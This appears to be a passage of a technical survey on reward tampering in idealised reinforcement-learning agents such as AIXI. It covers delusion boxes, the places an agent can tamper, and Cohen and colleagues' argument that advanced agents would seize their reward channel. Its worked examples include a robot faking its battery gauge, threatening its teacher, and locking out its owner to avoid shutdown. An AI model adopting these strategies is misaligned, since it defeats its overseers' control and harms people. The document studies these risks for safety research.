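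An agent that controls its own input can usually tamper with it, fixing it at whatever value gives the highest reward. This doesn't work for an agent that maximizes interactivity, because a constant input soon leaves it nothing to learn. But the linear networks in the experiment scored well without affecting anything beyond their own actions, so they would be useless to an owner who wanted a job done. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn useful tasks, but they have not shown it. The definition also counts everything that reaches the internal cells as input. Under the two rules, a blow that wrecks the machine is therefore another input followed by another internal state, and can't be distinguished from learning.

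## Conceptual analysis: where a reward signal can be located

The builder of an embodied agent must decide which part of the agent or its surroundings will produce the reward. The AIXI equation doesn't specify this, since it requires only a number in each cycle. In his 2012 survey, Hutter describes a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO, with AIXI as its brain. Cameras, microphones and other sensors supply its observations, and its actions drive a loudspeaker, the motors in its limbs and possibly some internal functions. Its reward combines the robot's own "well-being", for example its battery level and the condition of its parts, with reward or punishment from one or more teachers.

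The robot starts with almost no knowledge of the world. Hutter expects it to need a teacher at first, as the young of higher animals do, because otherwise it would run out of battery. He thinks it would probably not take "drugs" later, meaning hack its own reward system, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. But he lists manipulating or threatening the teacher as another way for it to get more reward. He offers these as first guesses about questions that nobody has properly explored.

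Whether the risk of running out of power deters the robot from hacking its reward depends on which part it hacks. If it jams the battery gauge at "full", it can no longer tell when it needs to charge, so it will probably run out of power and lose all later reward. If it instead overwrites the number that combines the two sources of reward, the gauge still works, so it can keep charging and receive the maximum reward for as long as it runs.

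### Drawing the line around the learner

Legg and Hutter say that a reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, since the universe itself does not define rewards for particular agents. A teacher's praise, for example, is just a sound until something converts it into a number. In humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain.

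*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) redraws the standard diagram of agent and environment, in which a "critic" in the environment scores the agent's behaviour. The paper splits the environment into an external part, the world outside the animal, and an internal part, everything inside the animal except the learner. All reward signals come from the internal part. The learner only makes decisions, which muscles in the internal part turn into movements. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains that the learner is just the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. The critic is part of the nervous system, and a decision might release a hormone rather than move a limb.

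In this picture, the reward signal can depend on the state of the body as well as on outside events. A pat on the head comes from outside, a drink of water is rewarding because the animal is thirsty, and recalling a pleasant memory requires nothing from outside. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. Rats tested after feeding ran slower immediately, before they could learn that the food was now worth less to them.

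Authors differ on where to divide "internal" from "external" reward. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) calls anything outside the brain "external", so the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day counts as external reward because it depends on temperature sensors in the body. The table shows where three parts of Hutter's robot would fall under each convention, assuming it also had a module that rewards curiosity.

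| Where the line runs | Teacher's button | Battery gauge | Curiosity module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the body (Hutter) | outside | inside | inside |
| Around the brain (Schmidhuber) | outside | outside | inside |
| Around the learner alone (Barto) | outside | outside | outside |

### Why the equation stays the same

The last row of the table leads to a general argument that any internal reward can count as external. Suppose a program $R$ computes the robot's reward from its battery level and sensor readings. If the agent is the learner alone, its environment consists of the outside world, the robot's body and $R$. Let $q$ be a program that describes how the world and the body respond to the learner's decisions. Adding $R$ to $q$ gives a longer program that outputs an observation and a reward in each cycle. AIXI already considers every program of this kind, so its equation does not have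 to change.

Adding $R$ to $q$ does lower the initial weight. If $R$ takes 20 bits to describe, the combined program starts with about a millionth of the weight that $q$ would have alone. Experience can make up for this, since AIXI permanently excludes any program that predicts a wrong reward. Singh and colleagues similarly say that their new diagram does "not materially change the RL framework" and only makes misunderstandings less likely.

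The argument requires that a computer can calculate the reward and that the reward does not depend on the learner's own calculations. A reward based on AIXI's beliefs violates both conditions. AIXI's beliefs are its weights over all programs, and since no computer can calculate these exactly, no candidate program could output this reward. A robot with a separate, computable model of the world would avoid the problem, because the boundary between agent and environment could be drawn between the learner and the model.

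The argument also concerns only what the learner receives. Classifying the gauge as part of the environment does not change its physical location, so a robot that could reach it with a screwdriver still can.

### What the location changes

The location of the reward matters partly because it can determine whether the agent knows the reward function. Standard AIXI has to learn it from experience. Suppose Hutter's robot has received a reward of 1 whenever its battery was full. The reward might depend on the charge or on the gauge's reading. As long as the gauge works, both explanations fit equally well, and only tampering with the gauge would show which is right.

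Designers can remove this uncertainty by writing the reward function into the agent's planning. The agent then chooses its action by

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} R(o_i)\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The candidate programs now output only observations, and the agent calculates the rewards itself. It does not need trial and error to find out what earns a reward. But it also knows from the start that a gauge stuck at "full" would earn the maximum reward, which standard AIXI would have to discover or infer.

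Location also affects how easily the agent's actions can reach the parts that produce the reward. To influence a teacher in another room, the robot has to persuade or deceive someone. To alter a gauge under its own casing, it needs a tool and some knowledge of its wiring. If the reward is a number in the same memory as the robot's planning program, a single instruction might change it. The AIXI equation doesn't represent these differences, but the candidate programs can.

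The last difference concerns an agent that can change its reward function. It could judge the change by the function it has now or by the one it will have afterwards. Let $R_i$ be the function in force in cycle $i$. When the agent makes its choice in cycle $k$, the two ways of valuing the future are

$$V_{\text{old}} = \sum_{i=k}^{m} R_k(o_i), \qquad V_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=k}^{m} R_i(o_i)$$

Suppose a cleaning robot has three cycles left. It can clean for a reward of 0.6 per cycle, or it can rewrite its reward function to return 1 for every observation and leave the room dirty, which the original function scores as 0. If the original function scores all three cycles, cleaning earns 1.8 and rewriting earns 0. If each cycle is scored by the function in force at the time, cleaning still earns 1.8, but rewriting earns 2, because the original function returns 0 in the first cycle and the new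 one returns 1 in each of the other two. Standard AIXI maximizes the total reward it expects to receive, so it follows the second rule and rewrites the function. An agent with the function in its planner could follow either rule, so its designers have to choose one.

### Six places to tamper

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, work out which parts of itself and its world an agent could gain by changing. They draw these parts as a causal graph, with an arrow from each part to the parts it affects. A dualistic agent's actions affect only the state of the environment, while a partially embedded agent's actions can also affect the parts that produce observations, beliefs or rewards. They use "wireheading" for interference with any of these parts, which is close to what Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering. In this approach, tampering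 with a part can benefit the agent only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

If the reward arrives as part of the percept, the reward signal is the only place worth attacking. The agent might also be able to alter its camera image, but this would not increase its reward, because the image has no causal effect on the reward.

If designers store a reward function in the machine, the agent can change that function, for example so that it returns the maximum reward for every state of the world. This function depends on the true state of the world, but in practice a machine has only its observations. If the reward depends on observations, the agent can increase it by changing the observation signal, for instance by feeding a false image into the cable behind the camera. It can also change the observation function, the process that turns the state of the world into an image.

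A cleaning robot that loses reward for every patch of dirt it sees can avoid the loss by closing its eyes. A reward function that uses the whole history of actions and observations can prevent this. For example, it could give a reward only when the robot has seen dirt in a place and later sees the same place clean. The robot would then have to keep its eyes open, although a convincing series of false images could still earn the reward. The robot would also have to store its history somewhere, and it might alter that record. Majha and colleagues do not list the record as a separate target for tampering.

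Another way to stop the robot from closing its eyes is to base the reward on its beliefs. If it believes there are three dirty patches and then shuts its eyes, a sensible method of updating its beliefs will leave the number at three. But the machine must store both the belief and the program that updates it, and the robot could change either one. It could overwrite the belief with "the room is spotless" or replace the program with one that treats every observation as evidence of a spotless room.

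| What the reward depends on | Formula | Parts worth tampering with |
|---|---|---|
| The percept | $(o_t, r_t) = f(s_t)$ | reward signal |
| The true state | $r_t = R_t(s_t)$ | reward signal, reward function |
| The observation | $r_t = R_t(o_t)$ | the above, plus observation signal and observation function |
| The history | $r_t = R_t(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_t o_t)$ | the same four |
| The belief | $r_t = R_t(b_t)$, with $b_t = B_t(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_t o_t)$ | the same four, plus the belief $b_t$ and its update rule $B_t$ |

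Each row moves the reward closer to what the designers care about or to what a real machine can calculate, and no row has fewer targets than the one above it. More targets do not always mean more danger, because some are harder to tamper with than others. A robot can easily cover a camera, but to edit a belief it must find the belief in memory and understand how it is stored. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule would have any reason to tamper with them. The rule specifies what the agent should conclude from evidence, but it does not physically prevent the agent from writing to its own memory.

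Majha and colleagues call an agent wirehead-vulnerable if its set of policies differs from that of a dualistic agent whenever the environment allows both kinds of agent. This definition is broad enough to count a robot that wipes its camera lens as wireheading, because wiping the lens changes the robot's observation function, even if the only purpose is to see better. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may include such useful repairs. They deliberately define vulnerability by the agent's policy rather than its reward, so the definition applies to any kind of agent but does not show whether the agent gains anything by tampering. They also simulated four of the six kinds of tampering.

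### Homeostatic reward

Hutter leaves open how his robot should calculate its "well-being". Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for animals that would also suit a machine. The body has $N$ regulated variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. Each has a current value $h_i$ and an ideal value $h_i^*$, called its setpoint. The animal's drive, or overall need, is its distance from the setpoints:

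$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

$H$ stands for all the current values together, and the constants $m$ and $n$ control how steeply need grows with distance. (Here $m$ has nothing to do with the length of AIXI's life.) If eating or charging changes the values by $K$, the reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so that the drive from a single variable is the square of its distance from the setpoint. A robot whose battery is 3 units too low has a drive of 9. Charging by one unit lowers the drive to 4 and earns a reward of 5. If the battery is only 1 unit too low, the same charge earns 1. Charging by 3 units at that point would overshoot the setpoint and earn −3. If the robot's temperature is also 3 units off, the first charge earns about 2.9 instead of 5, because one need reduces the value of satisfying another. Keramati and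 Gutkin find similar effects in animals. For example, hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Their main theorem states that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its total deviation from the setpoints as small as possible, provided it discounts future rewards. Their proof treats time as continuous, but a version with separate steps is short. If a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, with $\gamma$ below 1, then

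$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(D_t - D_{t+1}\big) = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The agent cannot change its initial drive $D_0$, so it maximises the left side by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out. An agent whose drive goes from 3 to 5 and then to 0 earns −2 and then 5, for a total of 3, the same as an agent whose drive goes straight from 3 to 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first agent's total falls to 2.5, while the second's is still 3.

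The simplest AIXI equation does not discount future rewards, so with this reward an AIXI robot's choices would depend only on its drive at the end of its life. It could let its battery run low for years as long as it survived to recharge in the last few cycles. Hutter's suggested reward, which is proportional to the battery level, avoids this problem because the robot receives more reward in every cycle in which its battery is fuller.

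Discounting creates a different problem. Under the formula, total reward can never exceed the initial drive. An agent that starts at its setpoint therefore has a total of at most 0, and less than 0 if it ever expects to need anything. As Martin and colleagues showed, AIXI treats death as a reward of 0. For an agent with no present needs, a sudden death that no sensor registers would then be at least as good as any future. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem doesn't cover this case. Designers could address it by assigning death a large drive.

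An agent in the model also needs a way to learn about danger. In one simulation, an agent started with no knowledge, 30 units from its setpoint, and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint, because each step away was punished immediately, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. Among 100,000 agents that each had 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals could learn to avoid extreme states without experiencing them, but this depends on the fatal limit being far enough away. If a deviation of 50 were fatal, at least one of these agents would have died while learning.

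Homeostatic reward depends on an estimate, because the benefit of food arrives long after the animal has tasted it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate $K$ and calculates the reward from that estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but did not learn to peck one that sent water directly to their stomachs, even though that water also reduced their thirst. The theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average. An estimate can be wrong, as when animals seek saccharin, which tastes nutritious but contains no calories.

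This approach is still in use. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine signals in animals that need salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* treats the processes inside the body as part of the agent's environment, as Singh and colleagues suggested.

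### Curiosity as compression progress

Needs alone do not explain everything animals do. Barto notes that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar just to look out of a window. A homeostatic robot with a full battery would gain nothing from exploring except easier charging later. Schmidhuber therefore supplements the agent's other rewards with a second internal reward that depends on how much the agent is learning.

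His agent stores everything it has observed and done, and a program called a compressor looks for patterns that describe this history in fewer bits. Let $h_{\le t}$ be the history up to time $t$, let $p_t$ be the compressor at that time, and let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$. The curiosity reward is the number of bits saved by the latest improvement:

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{\le t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{\le t+1})$$

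Both compressors have to be run on the same history. Suppose the old compressor encoded the first 1,000 bits of data in 700 bits. The history has since grown to 1,100 bits, which the new compressor encodes in 710. The old compressor would need 770 bits for the longer history, so the correct reward is 770 − 710 = 60. Comparing 710 with 700 would wrongly suggest that the compressor has got worse, because the 700 bits cover only the shorter history.

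An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to learn, because every observation is the same. A screen of random noise also gives it nothing to learn, because the noise has no patterns. Schmidhuber's agent soon stops getting reward from either, so it looks for things that it cannot yet compress but can learn to. Once it has learned them, the reward stops and it has to move on. Barto doubts that better prediction is the whole purpose of curiosity. He thinks prediction is useful because it helps an animal control its surroundings, and that curiosity should also reward practising skills.

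In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor is separate from the controller that chooses the actions, and the compressor's output is computable. The redescription argument therefore applies, and Schmidhuber says that AIXI could in principle serve as an ideal controller for this reward. Hutter asked whether AIXI needs an extra reward for curiosity. Schmidhuber answers that a universal agent would discover for itself when curiosity helps it earn external reward. But a real machine has limited computing power and may receive external reward only rarely, so he proposes building curiosity in from the start, assuming that it usually does more good than harm.

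A curious agent might do better to give itself an endless supply of puzzles that are just hard enough to learn from than to fix its camera on a single perfect image. Schmidhuber sees art and music as products of this kind of behaviour, but it would be of little use to an owner who wanted the agent to clean the floor.

The agent could also gain by attacking the compressor. Schmidhuber's procedure measures the new compressor, gives the reward, and then measures the same compressor again as the "old" one in the next round. If the controller could damage the compressor between those two measurements, the agent would receive no penalty for the damage and a reward for repairing it, and could do this repeatedly. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss this. Designers could prevent it by saving a copy of the compressor at the first measurement and testing that copy on the longer history as the "old" compressor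 in the next round, as long as the controller couldn't alter the copy.

### Are wireheading and specification gaming the only problems?

Majha and colleagues define misalignment as a divergence between an agent's goals and those of its designers. They conjecture that it takes only two forms, wireheading and specification gaming. When they state the claim more carefully, they limit it to reward functions that designers program in advance and never update.

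This limit excludes the half of Hutter's example in which the robot threatens its teacher. The threat might make the teacher press the reward button more often, even though no one has altered the button or the robot. One could treat the teacher as the reward function and call the threat wireheading, or treat her as part of the environment and call it specification gaming. Majha and colleagues' graphs include a human only at the beginning, to write the first reward function, so they do not determine which classification is correct.

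The two categories can also be hard to separate when the reward function is fixed. An animal that eats saccharine has only taken something from its environment and hasn't changed the machinery in its body that produces reward, so it is not wireheading by Majha and colleagues' definition. Yet the sweet taste gives the reward function false information about nutrition, much as the fake diamonds did in Everitt and colleagues' example of input tampering.

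An experiment by Singh and colleagues poses a more serious challenge, because the agent did worse than it could have even though nothing was wrong with the reward function. The agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes in the corners. Closed boxes contained food. To eat, the agent had to open a box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. The experimenters wanted the agent to eat as often as possible, and they tested 54,000 reward functions to see which produced the most meals over a lifetime.

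In one version, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half. The best reward function gave high rewards for having just eaten, but it also rewarded a hungry agent more for opening a box than for doing other things. With this function, the agent spent the first half learning to find and open the boxes. When the food appeared, it ran back and forth between them and ate from both. With the best function that distinguished only between being fed and hungry, the agent mostly waited near one box for it to close and ate less overall. This second function measured exactly what the experimenters wanted, and the agent didn't exploit a flaw in it or tamper with anything.

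One could reply that the second agent's failure isn't misalignment because it had the right goal and just learned poorly. But then the first agent is a problem for the conjecture, because its goal did differ from the experimenters'. Unlike them, it valued opening boxes for its own sake, and it did so without gaming or wireheading. Majha and colleagues could save the conjecture by counting a difference in goals as misalignment only if it leads to worse results for the designers. That would exclude both agents, but nobody could then identify misalignment by comparing goals alone, since the same reward for opening boxes can be harmful if it is slightly too strong. Agents with some of the other functions in the search kept both boxes open more often than the agent with the best one did, and they ate less because they didn't stop to take the food.

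## Proofs about ideal agents that can reach their own reward

A causal graph can show that an agent has a path to its own reward, but not whether the agent would take it. The agent might get more reward by doing its task, or it might never discover the path. AIXI's equation determines all of its actions, so researchers can try to derive what AIXI and its close relatives would do. They have produced a few short proofs about very small worlds and some longer arguments that rest on assumptions about the real world.

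### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave an ideal agent direct control over its own inputs. (They are the same two researchers who published the space-time embedding model a year later.) They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. In each cycle the agent sends out an ordinary action and also a small program $d_t$ for the box to run. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

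$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box likely enough for their arguments to hold. They then compare four agents that choose actions by the same equation and differ only in what they value and how they weight the future.

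The reward-maximising agent, of which AIXI is a special case, receives its reward as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, because honest work cannot earn more than 1 even in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

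$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. An agent that already earns 1 in every cycle has no reason to touch the box.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations satisfy a fixed goal, and each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching that goal. Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal, but the real work takes ten cycles. By Ring and Orseau's bound, the agent will show itself those three observations once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. This threshold falls as the real work takes longer.

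The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A complicated world lowers its utility, because it keeps making mistakes until it identifies the program behind that world. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the number of mistakes is roughly the length of that program in bits. The agent makes fewer mistakes learning only that the world contains a delusion box than learning everything else about the world. Once it considers a box more likely than not, it programs the box to print something predictable and makes no more mistakes.

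The knowledge-seeking agent tries to exclude as many candidate environments as it can by some future date. Suppose half the weight belongs to environments without a box, and the other half is split equally among four environments with one. If the agent uses the box to show itself a sequence it chose, it can rule out the environments without a box, but the other four all predict exactly what it sees, so half the weight remains. If it watches the inner environment instead, it can eventually narrow the candidates to one, with an eighth of the weight. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently, because it can already predict a sequence it wrote.

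Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But they intended only for it to learn. It might take a kitchen apart to find out how the stove works, and its owner could not ask it to cook. Schmidhuber's curious agent soon loses interest in random noise, but the knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to keep watching a noisy screen, because every unpredictable digit rules out many candidate programs.

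Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still see the world clearly, because the reward is only one part of its observation and it can overwrite that part alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their whole observation, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to what happens to people who take drugs.

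### When the world can rewrite the agent

All four agents are immortal and lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau had already introduced a form of death in a companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). In that paper, the environment could read the agent's code but not change it, while the agent could rewrite itself. Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal because it could turn itself into a program that no longer pursued its utility. Everitt and three co-authors later concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function.

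In the delusion paper, the environment can also write to the agent's code, as in the first stage of the later space-time model. In each cycle, the agent now chooses a program for the box along with its action and the proposed next version of its code.

Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become very timid. They describe a world that deletes the agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes a particular action, then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes safe or even useful for survival.

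Their main result is that a reward maximiser with a delusion box can behave exactly like this survival agent. They derive it for a small special case in which the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to 0. The original code keeps the reward at 1 while it runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The total reward is therefore the number of cycles in which the code stays intact. This is also the survival agent's score for every history, so the two agents make the same choices.

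The equivalence depends on what the simpleton does with the box. If it left the box set to 1, the reward would keep arriving after the original program was gone, and the original would have no reason to protect itself. Standard AIXI has no comparable reason to protect its code in either case, as the anvil problem showed.

Under the threat of modification, the goal-seeking agent needs real observations to stay alive but false ones to satisfy its goal. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might look for a safe state before it turns the box on, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it might pursue the goal honestly if that is less dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent faces the same conflict more severely, because it makes prediction errors whenever it learns about a danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, since it can't learn without it, but survival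 alone has no value to it.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" and claim few of them as theorems. The support varies a good deal.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The reward maximiser uses the box | Short derivation, given a high enough probability that the box exists |
| The goal-seeking agent uses the box | Short derivation on the same condition |
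| The prediction-seeking agent uses the box | Informal argument from a known bound on prediction errors |
| The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently | Informal argument for an agent that already knows its environment |
| The survival agent stops exploring in some worlds | A constructed world and a proof technique from earlier work on AIXI |
| The reward maximiser behaves like the survival agent | Derivation for an agent that knows its environment and has only two possible programs |
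| The knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent | Argument about a simpler agent that seeks surprises |

For agents that still have to learn about their environment, they expect the same behaviour in the long run but do not prove it.

### Would AIXI take drugs?

Ring and Orseau's result conflicts with Hutter's 2012 judgement that his AIXI robot would probably avoid "drugs" because they would kill it, though he did direct readers to their paper. Bill Hibbard, who has proposed a way to prevent reward corruption, credits Hutter in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* with raising the possibility that an agent might corrupt the source of its reward. By 2016 Hutter had changed his view. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) write that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor,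 and that this makes reinforcement learning a poor choice for generally intelligent agents.

Since AIXI values death at 0, Hutter's reasoning is correct for any drug that kills. Whether tampering has to kill is easier to judge with numbers, which are invented here and come from none of these papers. Give his robot 100 steps and a reward of

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{battery reading}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{teacher's score})$$

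If the robot leaves its battery gauge alone and averages 0.8 on both the battery reading and the score, it earns 80 over 100 steps. If it makes the gauge always read 1 and never charges again, it earns 0.9 per step, but its battery runs out after 10 steps, for a total of 9. If it makes the gauge always read 1 but still charges, it earns 0.9 in all 100 steps, for a total of 90.

The robot therefore ranks careful tampering first, honest work second and careless tampering last. Careful tampering requires some way to know when to charge, such as a clock or a hack that leaves the gauge itself working. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser does much the same when it replaces its reward and leaves the rest of its observations intact.

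The owner could restore the deterrent. Suppose that after every step there is a 1% chance that she notices the false reading and switches the robot off for good. Careful tampering then earns about 57 on average, well below the 80 for honest work. Even a 0.25% chance per step would make honest work slightly better. But this only holds while the robot can't interfere with her. Hutter's argument doesn't rule out a plan in which the robot spends the first five steps locking her out, earning nothing, and then tampers safely for the remaining 95, for a total of 85.5.

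### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered its delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a reason why a capable agent would look for one. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, and Cohen explains it step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

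The argument starts with an imaginary device that removes the difficulty of defining a good goal. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis, as Cohen calls it, is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's image. An agent that acted on the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world.

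The agent cannot tell from ordinary experience whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees, just as the robot cannot tell whether its reward follows its charge or its gauge. But it can test this by placing a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera and seeing which number it receives as reward. The reward will match the paper, because it comes through the camera. AIXI would then exclude every program in which the reward follows the box.

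How likely the proximal hypothesis must be before the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has left. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per cycle and $n$ cycles remain. If the reward follows the box, holding up a sheet marked "1" wastes 0.1 of reward in one cycle. If it follows the camera, the agent gains 0.2 in that cycle and can leave the sheet in place to gain 0.2 in every later one. With a probability $p$ for the proximal hypothesis, and ignoring how anybody might react to the sheet, the test pays on average when

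$$0.2\,n\,p > 0.1\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2n+1}$$

With five cycles left, $p$ has to exceed about 9%. This threshold falls to about 0.5% with 100 cycles left, and to about one in two million with a million left. A long-lived agent should therefore test even hypotheses it considers far-fetched.

An appendix to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, contains an earlier form of the argument. In this version, the reward comes from a human operator in Oxford, or from a camera that does the same job. On one hypothesis, taking over the operator's keyboard would increase the agent's reward. On the other, the agent acts in a very detailed model of the world, and its reward is the satisfaction of the operators inside that model. A Bayesian agent gains by trying to take over the keyboard, because it learns from the result which strategy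 to follow from then on.

Once the agent has learned that its reward depends on what the camera sees, a sheet of paper would raise its reward, but only until someone removed the paper or switched the agent off. As in the robot example, the agent does better over a long future if it can prevent that. Cohen adds that further precautions never become useless. If the agent could reduce the chance of ever losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million, it would, since nothing in its goal gives it a reason to save energy. Asteroids and cosmic rays threaten the camera too. In their article, Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives growing food as an example of what would then become impossible.

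The interviewer objected that an agent able to do all this could more easily change the number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people might still shut the agent down the next day. It would also have to secure the computer, so changing the number would replace only the paper in its plan.

### Which assumptions can fail

Cohen and his co-authors set out the assumptions behind their conclusion so that critics can reject them one at a time. Cohen describes six in the interview. For each one, the table gives a case where it might not hold, and most of these cases come from the interview.

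| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow system that does one job well without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally and recognises the value of information | An agent built to expect the worst from anything untried |
| It does not consider the proximal hypothesis vastly less likely than the distal one | A chess program |
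| Experiments cost it little | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
| Some plan within its power would secure its reward against everyone else | An agent that can only show text to a person sealed in a room with it |
| It beats less capable opponents whenever winning is possible | Opponents as capable as it is |

AIXI satisfies the assumption about rational planning by construction, and it considers every computable hypothesis about where its reward comes from. Whether it gives the proximal hypothesis enough weight to test it depends on program length. If the proximal hypothesis takes 20 bits more to describe than its rival, it starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. In the example above, an agent with 100 cycles left would then ignore the hypothesis, but an agent with a million cycles left would test it.

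For a chess program, the gap is much larger. The hypothesis "I am rewarded when I win" is short, while the alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it and how that computer decides who has won. Cohen thinks a program limited to chess moves would never investigate the alternative, and it has almost no means of doing so. But a robot that already needs a detailed model of cameras, cables and people would need few extra bits to describe a reward that depends on the camera. The assumption therefore becomes more plausible as the agent's work becomes more general.

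The interviewers proposed showing the agent pieces of paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent can then form a new proximal hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer than the old one and fits just as well. He said enough complications of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too unlikely to test, and he would like someone to work out whether they could.

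The assumption that the agent can secure its reward against everyone is harder to assess, because it concerns the world as well as the agent. The interviewer pointed out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and asked whether several equally capable agents might keep one another in check. Cohen expects them to cooperate, because each would give up little by defending the sources of all their rewards. He also thinks less capable overseers would have no reason to refuse a stronger agent's offer of maximum reward forever. This assumes that the overseers would tamper with their own reward if they could, and an overseer that did not satisfy one of the earlier assumptions might refuse.

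It is also unclear whether an agent with the distal hypothesis would be safe outside the thought experiment. The magic box measures how good the world is and is correct by definition, a guarantee no real measure would have. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that human preferences are too complex to write down and that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe when it pursues any fixed goal defined by outcomes. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. Cohen is less worried about misspecified goals. He thinks that an agent that really maximised a person's satisfaction would at least have to bring about a fairly good world. He dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would solve the problem,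 whereas even a perfectly specified reward has to reach the agent through some device.

Cohen and his co-authors have not proved a theorem about AIXI, and they do not quantify terms such as "sufficiently advanced" and "cost little". Cohen says that the argument moves the uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. He thinks the required level of capability is extremely unlikely to be out of reach, but he finds it plausible, though not particularly likely, that reaching it will take another 80 years.

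### Do trained systems aim at reward?

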